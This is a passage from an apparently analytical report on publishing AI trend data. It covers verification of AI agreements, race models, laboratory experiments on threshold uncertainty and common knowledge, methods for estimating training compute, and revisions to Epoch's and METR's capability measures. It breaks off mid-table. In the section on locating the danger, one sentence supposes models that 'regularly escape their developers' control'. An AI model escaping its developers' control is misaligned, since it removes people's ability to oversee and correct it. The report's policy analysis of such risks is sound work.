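Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections.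 Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to see and which other secrets are kept in the same place. For AI, it varies greatly with the type of data.

Publishing a country's total number of AI chips poses little security risk because the figure doesn't identify a target for attackers or reveal how to build a better model. Analysts can also estimate the total from sales and trade records without entering a data center. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data and algorithms because it needs so much physical equipment. However, publishing the total lets rivals see how they compare, which carries the risks already described, and the figure can confirm compliance only with a limit on the total number of chips.

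Data center locations are more sensitive. Some proposals for cooperation between the United States and China rely on each side's ability to sabotage or destroy the other's data centers, which requires knowing where they are. Major powers have their own satellites, so publishing locations probably helps them less than it helps terrorists and smaller states. Inspectors inside a building would learn more, such as how it gets its power and who guards it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, which would leave inspectors fewer other secrets to see.

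Training methods are the most harmful information to disclose, because a rival that learns them can use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that models, data and code most need protection from theft. It also says that checking compliance with most rules on AI development requires identifying which models, data and code a developer used. The trade-off is therefore worst for rules about how developers train their models.

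One possible solution is to test secret material in a data center that both sides have checked and trust, and to release only the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that such a data center, together with special monitoring hardware, could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

Published trend data can hint that a developer has improved its training methods without revealing what those methods are. If a model scores far above others trained with the same compute, rivals learn that its developer has probably found a more efficient method worth copying or stealing.

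According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly, that basis for restraint might be missing, and better monitoring wouldn't supply it.

### Rough, late and partly known already

Both race models assume that public information reveals each side's exact capability. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that they did not model uncertain information. Real trend data is rough and late, and the leaders may already know much of it.

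Rough public data could be safer than precise data. Estimates of chip stocks can show that the United States is far ahead of China, but not which of two similar companies has more compute. They could therefore calm rivals who are far apart without showing close rivals that they are level. Capability scores, however, can reveal a close race to everyone. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were only five points apart on Epoch AI's index.

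Rough data can also mislead, as American estimates of Soviet missiles did. Compute is only part of capability in these models, so a country with fewer chips but better methods may be more capable than it looks. Even exact figures for compute wouldn't show how dangerous the race is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but whether this makes its arrival more or less likely to end in catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

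Delay is a more serious weakness when rivals are trying to hold back together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modeled two firms that can keep pace with safety research or race ahead of it. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and releases lag development by six months. A firm that starts racing will gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival notices, and it can keep that lead even if the rival races in response.

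Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, restraint fails whatever the lag. When the danger is moderate, restraint can last only if the lag is below a certain limit, and when the danger is high enough, restraint is possible with any lag. Public capability scores mostly cover released models, so they arrive too late to eliminate this lag. The paper suggests letting outside evaluators such as METR track models inside the companies before release.

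Faster reporting doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and each firm is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. When trust is intermediate, quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, because it loses less by waiting. Stopping without waiting becomes the better choice again only when detection is faster still.

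Publishing a figure gives leaders who already know it no new reason to change course, except that each can now be sure the others have seen it. The top companies study each other's models closely, so publication can do only limited harm or good among them. Lawmakers, the public, and companies or countries further behind learn the most. Some of those further behind may give up, but others may enter the race because they now know what is achievable.

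The case for publishing is strongest for broad figures on compute. They are too rough for close rivals to tell that they are evenly matched, and they give attackers little help. They could also prevent a repeat of the "missile gap" scare, in which the United States raced against a Soviet arsenal that barely existed.

The best argument against publishing is that openness may be safe early in a race but dangerous near the end. Publishers would then have to stop at the right moment, and nobody can be sure when that is. They also can't take back what they have already released. A database that did no harm when progress was uncertain could still guide rivals once a small lead had become decisive.

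This argument is weaker if rivals can make agreements, which the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu leave out. Without an agreement, a company that learns its rival has caught up can respond only by speeding up or taking less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that under an agreement, the same information lets each side check that the other is holding back. Detailed, up-to-date data on unreleased AI models therefore seems safer if inspectors hold it under an agreement than if it is published without one.

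## Laboratory experiments on shared information and known thresholds

The game-theory models assume that players work out their best move and expect others to do the same. Economists and psychologists have had people play similar games for small amounts of money, and the results only partly match the theory.

### A loss that everyone shares

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of that money. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

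A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%, and even then half the groups narrowly missed it. The students knew exactly where the threshold was but could not discuss who would pay.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and varied what they knew. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost about €15, which could come out of a separate €20 endowment. Before contributing, each player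 proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw these figures, but they were not binding.

Ten groups played under each of four conditions. When a value was uncertain, players knew its range, and a computerized spinning wheel picked the value after they had contributed.

| Uncertain | Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average group contribution |
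|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Size of the loss | 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold | 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. This is because a player who knows the threshold can tell when their own chips will prevent the loss. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have given 15 chips each. Giving another 15 costs the last player €6, returns €0.75 and prevents the loss, which is worthwhile even if the loss turns out to be only €10. Holding back a single chip would bring on the whole loss, so nobody gains by giving slightly less.

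If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no chip is decisive. Each chip in that range cuts the chance of a €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes it, and returns another €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its owner €1 and brings back €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group. Each player would rather have the others contribute, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

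Players also kept their promises more often when they knew the threshold, with 98% giving at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed higher targets, 166 chips on average instead of 152, but 82% gave less than they had pledged. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they used proposals to encourage others to give. Ambitious public promises may therefore be a poor sign of restraint when nobody knows where the dangerous threshold is.

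### How precisely the danger must be known

The theory behind these experiments, which Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, set out for climate treaties, implies that cooperation should survive a small amount of uncertainty about the threshold. For this game, the widest range that players should be able to cope with is:

widest range = loss / (cost of an expensive chip − its return to the giver) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

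Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using three narrower ranges and 300 more students. They compared the results with two conditions from the earlier experiment.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
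| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 condition, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss had between a 30% and an 80% chance of doing so. When the range was 20 chips wide instead of 10, every group was certain to fail. Ten groups per condition is a small sample, but across both experiments none of the 40 groups with a range wider than 15.8 chips avoided the loss. If such groups had a true success rate above about 7%, 40 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

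The worse the catastrophe players expect, the less precisely they need to know where it begins, so scientists don't always have to locate a danger to within 3%. By the same formula, cooperation would survive even the range from 100 to 200 if each player stood to lose €95. This is encouraging for people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, but only if the governments concerned also expect a loss on that scale.

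In reality, governments would start with a vague idea of the danger and learn more over time. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this situation with 240 people in groups of six, using a ten-round game like the 2008 one. Players who missed the threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

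Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, on average, compared with 42% for groups that received no further information about it. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 didn't help, leaving the chance at 38%. A warning that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61%, but with only ten groups in each condition, this improvement could have been luck. There is stronger evidence that the narrower warning raised contributions in the second half of the game.

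Even after the narrower warning, only two of the ten groups contributed enough to rule out disaster, which would have taken $22 from each member over the whole game. Most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a roughly even chance of disaster. Publishing a range may lead negotiators to settle on its midpoint even when its upper end is only slightly more expensive.

Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which groups that faced an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups with no threshold.

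### Messengers and loudspeakers

In the threshold games, everyone had the same information and knew that everyone had it. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) instead varied what people knew about each other's knowledge. Participants played butchers and bakers who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to make hot dogs and buns together for a larger one, which they earned only if their partner also chose to work together.

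In the private condition, a messenger told a player that working together would pay well that day, but the player didn't know what the partner had heard. In two shared conditions, the player also knew that the partner had heard the news. In one of these, the player knew that the partner knew the player had heard it too. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the news to both.

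Kyle Thomas gave rounded results in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015): about 15% of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge. In a lecture to the Association for Psychological Science (APS), his co-author Steven Pinker put the figures at about 10%, just under half and about 90%, according to APS's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reported that the research consisted of four experiments on 1,033 people.

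Players received the same news about profits in every condition, so the differences in their behavior came from how they received it and what they learned about their partners. This is good evidence that a public announcement can change behavior without revealing new facts about the world. However, the effect might come from the loudspeaker itself rather than from reasoning about what others know.

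De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) looked directly for recursive reasoning about what others know in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. In one of their studies, people watched videos of two security guards who saw a coffee spill. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5% of viewers accepted a claim that attributed 18 layers of "he knows that she knows" to them. When each guard watched from hiding, 17.5% accepted it. Most people therefore correctly infer common knowledge from a public event, but a sizable minority infer it when there is none.

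In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) designed a two-person game in which the most profitable choice was safe only if a certain fact was common knowledge. The rules ensured that it never was. Players could know the fact, know that the other knew it, and so on, but only for a finite number of layers. In three experiments with 802 participants, people with only a few layers of knowledge behaved as if they had common knowledge. They said they were about as certain as people with more layers, and they paid heavy penalties when their choices failed to match.

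This is the opposite of what Rubinstein's e-mail game predicts for perfectly rational players. Private messages between governments may therefore be enough for both sides to attempt restraint, which weakens the argument that only public data can achieve this. But officials might also place too much trust in an understanding they have never stated openly. Public data would then still be useful, because it would give them better grounds for confidence.

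### Do people rely too much on public figures?

Morris and Shin warned that people who want to match one another will give a public estimate extra weight, so its errors will also get extra weight. Cornand and Heinemann tested this in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2010). Participants gave the public signal more weight than an equally precise private one, but the difference was smaller than the theory predicts. Even when their only goal was to match each other, they used their private signals, which prevented full coordination.

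One explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. In the earlier example from Morris and Shin's model, fully rational players give the public estimate 80% of the weight, but someone who assumes that everyone else ignores other people's choices gives it 69%. Cornand and Heinemann calculated that a more precise public signal always raises expected welfare when people reason at this level. Limited reasoning therefore makes the harm Morris and Shin described less likely, but also means a published figure will coordinate people less than the theory suggests. For example, an intelligence agency with its own estimate of a rival's compute probably won't ignore that estimate just because a public one exists.

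In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), participants chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid more if enough others also chose it. They behaved similarly whether everyone saw the same information or each person received a private signal, though common information shifted them somewhat toward the outcome that was best for all of them.

The effect was probably so much smaller than the loudspeaker's because players in the private condition of the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues knew that the others had received similar signals. Butchers and bakers with private knowledge couldn't tell whether their partners had heard anything. Publishing data may thus do the most good when governments don't know how well informed their rivals are, and relatively little when each already assumes that the other has good intelligence.

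### From students to states

In laboratory experiments, researchers set the payoffs, change one condition at a time and usually assign people to conditions at random, so they can attribute a difference in behavior to the change they made. Historical cases rarely allow this because researchers can't rerun events, such as the Cold War with better missile estimates.

The results transfer less easily to governments. Barrett and Dannenberg's players were equals with the same costs and possible loss, while the United States has far more compute than China. Inequality can make cooperation harder. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment in which the software made three players in each group contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left those three richer. The richer players went on paying much less. Groups did far better when they could make pledges,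 because the richer players used them to signal that they would compensate the others.

Unlike parties to an AI agreement, players in the threshold games couldn't hide resources, and they could trust the software to report every contribution correctly. The games therefore can't show how cooperation holds up when one side may be cheating in secret, which is the main worry in such an agreement.

Governments also answer to voters, officials and companies. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) modelled some of this by having representatives play the shared-loss game for their groups and face re-election. People chose representatives who pressured the other side into cooperating, so negotiators may behave differently from students who play for themselves. These games also can't reproduce the fear of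 losing a war, because players have only a few euros at stake.

### Locating the danger

In the threshold games, players could count contributions exactly, but some didn't know where the danger began. AI trend data shows roughly how much compute developers use, but nobody knows how much would be dangerous, or whether any fixed amount marks the boundary. Experts also disagree about how closely compute tracks danger. If governments thought the danger began somewhere between 10^27 and 10^29 FLOP, measuring every training run to within 1% wouldn't narrow that range.

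The experiments suggest that a precise public measure would help most if it narrowed the range in which the threshold could lie. Safety tests might do this if, for instance, they showed that models above a certain capability score regularly escape their developers' control. Governments could then use a compute figure to judge how close they were to the threshold, provided they also agreed on how compute relates to that score.

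Governments could also create a threshold by agreeing on a cap on compute and a penalty for exceeding it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement for climate change, citing the trade restrictions that helped protect the ozone layer. Everyone would know exactly where the cap was but could still be unsure who had exceeded it, so accurate compute data would matter a great deal. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute use has a margin of error of more than 25% in each direction. With data that rough, exceeding the cap slightly would raise a country's chance of punishment only slightly, so the penalty would have to be much larger to deter it.

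## How accurately outsiders can estimate compute and capability

Outsiders can usually estimate a model's training compute to within a factor of two if its developer publishes a few basic facts. Most leading developers no longer publish these facts, so the estimates are least accurate for the models that governments care about most.

### Counting operations directly

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two direct methods. One starts from the hardware:

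training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is how fast the chips actually run, as a share of their peak speed. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

The other method starts from the model itself:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

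Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

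Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A more detailed calculation that allows for the extra work of processing long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, which is only slightly higher.

Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100s. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second, half its 8-bit speed. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, it would have taken about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible because large training runs usually last two to four months.

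Someone who knew only the number of chips would be much less certain. Two months at 20% utilisation comes to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and four months at 60% comes to 1.0 × 10^26, six times as much.

Erben and colleagues cite earlier work by Sevilla and others, which found that the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. This agreement is good evidence for both methods because they use different inputs. The evidence is weaker if all the inputs come from a developer with a reason to mislead, since the developer could choose figures that match.

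An error of a factor of two in a compute estimate hardly affects a long-term trend. Frontier training compute doubles about every five months, so the error is equivalent to misdating a model by about five months. The same error matters a lot near a legal threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, because a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be on either side of it.

Disagreement about what to count can matter more than measurement error. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one, the total could be counted as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, though they acknowledge that developers could exploit this to hide compute. They would also exclude compute used for abandoned experiments and for generating synthetic training data, although the preamble to the EU's AI Act suggests that synthetic data generation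 should count.

They prefer the hardware method for regulators. It works for any training technique, and chip counts reveal less about a developer's methods than details of its model and data do. But it misses work done on other companies' hardware, and it can't distinguish between kinds of computation if a rule counts only some of them.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models achieve more with the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

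To test the method, Epoch left out models of known compute and estimated them from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Four of the results were:

| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
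| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

The error for Qwen2.5 72B was smaller than average, but it still put the model on the wrong side of 10^25.

The test may also overstate the method's accuracy. All the models Epoch names in it are open-weight models, which anyone can download, but Epoch mostly needs the method for closed models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If those companies get more capability out of each operation, the method will overestimate the compute used to train their models. Epoch declined to use it for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for a similar reason. That model came out later than the others, so progress in training methods would probably have made the estimate too high.

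Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models either. These models, such as OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering. The extra computation raises their scores without adding to their training compute, so a curve fitted to ordinary models would probably overestimate their training compute. Most frontier models now reason this way, so the method is of little use at the frontier. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about how it trained them.

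Compute figures derived from scores also can't be used to test how well compute predicts capability, which matters for legal thresholds, because the method already assumes a relationship between the two.

### The models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch used all three methods for its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It searched recent releases from large developers, the top of benchmark leaderboards, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models, and it gave each estimate a confidence label.

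| Label | Models | Example | Basis for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data |
| Low precision | 14 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated hardware and training time |
| Speculative | 10 | OpenAI's o3, no figure | Likely built on a large model; developer's hardware |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and none of the 19 has a high-precision estimate. Eight of the ten speculative entries have no figure. Epoch included them because they performed very well, or were probably built on models that did, and because their developers had enough chips.

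Some of the other estimates rest on thin evidence. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP from that figure. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP anyway, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model that had used that much.

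Epoch also found 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP but couldn't confidently rule out. If every speculative entry was wrong, the count would fall to 23, and if all 22 of these models were above the threshold, it would rise to 55. Neither extreme is likely, but a regulator planning how many staff to hire would want a narrower range.

The list is now well out of date. It doesn't include Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of, and no newer count of similar detail appears to have replaced it. Forecasts vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' intervals for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 models to 2,007.

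### Finding the hardware

Estimating who holds compute is hard mainly because outsiders never hear about most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It includes only systems that used AI chips on a single campus and had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading system at the time.

The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster", covering 12 days at a time, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from the results. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites and about 2,500 possible systems, which they checked by hand. They also used existing lists of supercomputers, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

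By comparing the dataset with outside estimates of chip production and purchases, they concluded that it held 10% to 20% of world capacity. Coverage varied greatly:

| Hardware | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| All Nvidia H100s and H200s | 20–37% |
| Google's TPUs | Under 4% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| ByteDance's comparable Nvidia chips | 3% |
| All 16-bit computing power in China | 10–20% |

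Nvidia sells to many customers and gains from publicity about their projects, while Google mostly uses its TPUs itself and has little reason to describe more than a few large systems. Pilz and colleagues suggest that some companies say nothing to keep rivals unsure of their position.

A sample of 15% would be more than enough if it were random, so uneven coverage is a bigger problem than low coverage. The dataset puts 75% of computing power in the United States and 15% in China. If it captured 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's, China's true share would be about 25%. If the American and Chinese rates were reversed, it would be about 8%. Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative, but it's impossible to tell from the data whether China has a tenth of the world's AI compute or a quarter.

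The dataset is probably better for measuring growth in the computing power of the leading systems, since companies are more likely to announce their largest ones. The researchers found that this computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 2.7. That interval reflects only the scatter among known systems. The dataset may be missing some of the leaders too, since it had a plausible match for only about half of the 25 largest known training runs.

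The researchers' cost estimates for individual systems are much rougher than their power estimates. They calculated power use from chip specifications for 85% of systems, and their estimates correlated closely with the figures that some owners had published. The cost estimates have a 90% interval of about a factor of three in each direction, because chip buyers negotiate discounts in private.

### Why the Chinese entries are anonymous

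In *GPU Clusters*, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues kept their method for finding Chinese systems secret to protect their sources. They explained that some Chinese websites cited in public reports had later lost content or been replaced with malware. The public version of their data also omits the names and links of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications to one significant figure, so a cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000.

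The precaution is reasonable, but readers can't check the Chinese entries themselves. This makes the figures easier to dismiss, and so less useful for creating common knowledge. The precaution also shows that openly citing a source can destroy it, a drawback of publication that the theoretical models leave out.

An appendix to the paper discusses whether Chinese owners have become more secretive. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the United States often imposed sanctions after Chinese organizations announced new supercomputers, because it suspected military uses. China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. That same year, the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China, which gave owners another reason to keep quiet, especially if they were using smuggled chips.

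The researchers nevertheless found that this secrecy had little effect on their coverage. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. The dataset covered between 10% and 20% of Chinese computing power in every year from 2020 to 2024, based on estimates from the market research firm IDC. This comparison supports their finding only if the same secrecy didn't affect IDC's estimates.

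### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it then fell to about 41, and that training compute was among the topics on which the 13 companies disclosed least.

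The fall in scores overstates the change in companies' behavior. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several criteria stricter, added new ones, and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score, 14. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which stricter criteria could easily explain. Stricter criteria are a less convincing explanation for the losses of 14 points at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, particularly since IBM and Writer improved their scores under the same rules.

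Companies have also stopped sharing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP, but gave no figure in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in 2025 for basic information about their models, a category that includes model size. Outsiders can't use the parameter formula without knowing a model's size.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate compute well even when a developer has a low transparency score, because a single reliable chip count can be more useful for this than a long report on other subjects. Epoch rates its figures for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3 as high precision, for example, because xAI and Elon Musk had made enough public statements about the hardware and training.

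Asking companies directly has worked in the past. In 2024 the index's researchers began requesting reports from developers instead of relying on what was already public, and several companies revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% that year to 30% in 2025, so outsiders can't count on companies to keep disclosing this information voluntarily.

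### Tests that stop working

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can measure its capability without the developer's help, unlike its training compute. But benchmarks usually stop being useful within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

Combining tests in an index postpones the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates models' capability from their scores alone, without using release dates or compute. The estimates therefore don't assume a steady trend, so researchers can use them to look for sudden accelerations.

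The index still depends on some tests being the right difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model qualifies only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Tests also differ in how sharply they separate models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on Epoch's scale, but raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

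Scores near 100% are a particular problem because the index's S-shaped curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability. Epoch therefore treats any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticized the index for depending on it.

Under the formula, a score of 99.9% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99%. The effect on a model's overall score should be much smaller, since the index combines many tests and allows for noise. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading entries are only five points apart, so even a small effect could matter to anyone using the index to judge how close the leading developers are.

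Epoch changed its statistical method for the ECI on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. Epoch now reports a 90% interval for each score. The intervals describe a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty because they define the scale.

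The three-point rise in GPT-6 Astra's score between September and November may partly reflect this change. Near the middle of a test's range, a three-point difference corresponds to about 15 percentage points on ARC-AGI and about 6 on WeirdML.

### How METR's trend line moved

METR has had to revise its time horizons too. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually finds out how long each task takes by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

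METR (2026) revised its estimates in January after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and switching to different testing software. The changes for some periods were substantial:

| Period | Old doubling time | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The unchanged figure for the whole period is less reassuring than it looks, because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The revision raised estimated growth since 2023 from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. A planner forecasting when the time horizon would grow eightfold would have had to make the date more than three months earlier.

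The trend became steeper because estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. METR cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, to 3.6 minutes, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, to 214 minutes. The new estimates generally lay within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the old interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours, and the new one from just under three hours to 12 hours.

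METR thought the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measured slightly different things. It considered the new set better overall. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its measurements. Revisions like these are normal in good statistical work, and METR published its data and explained the reasons. But an agreement based on a time horizon would have to specify which version of the measure it used.

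The longest tasks are the weakest part of the measure. The January set had 31 tasks that METR expected to take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

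If two governments had agreed to act when a model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, the May tests could have shown that models were getting close to the range where measurement fails, but couldn't have reliably shown whether a model had passed 40 hours. For such a trigger to work, testers would need to build and time much longer tasks, and do so faster than the models improve.

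## The record of lawmaking: training-compute thresholds in Europe and the United States

Lawmakers have used training compute more than any other AI trend data. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, but has no test scores until the model exists. Five rules in Europe and the United States have used a compute threshold to identify models that need extra attention, and the Trump administration has ended two of those rules.

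| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What crossing it sets off | Status in December 2026 |
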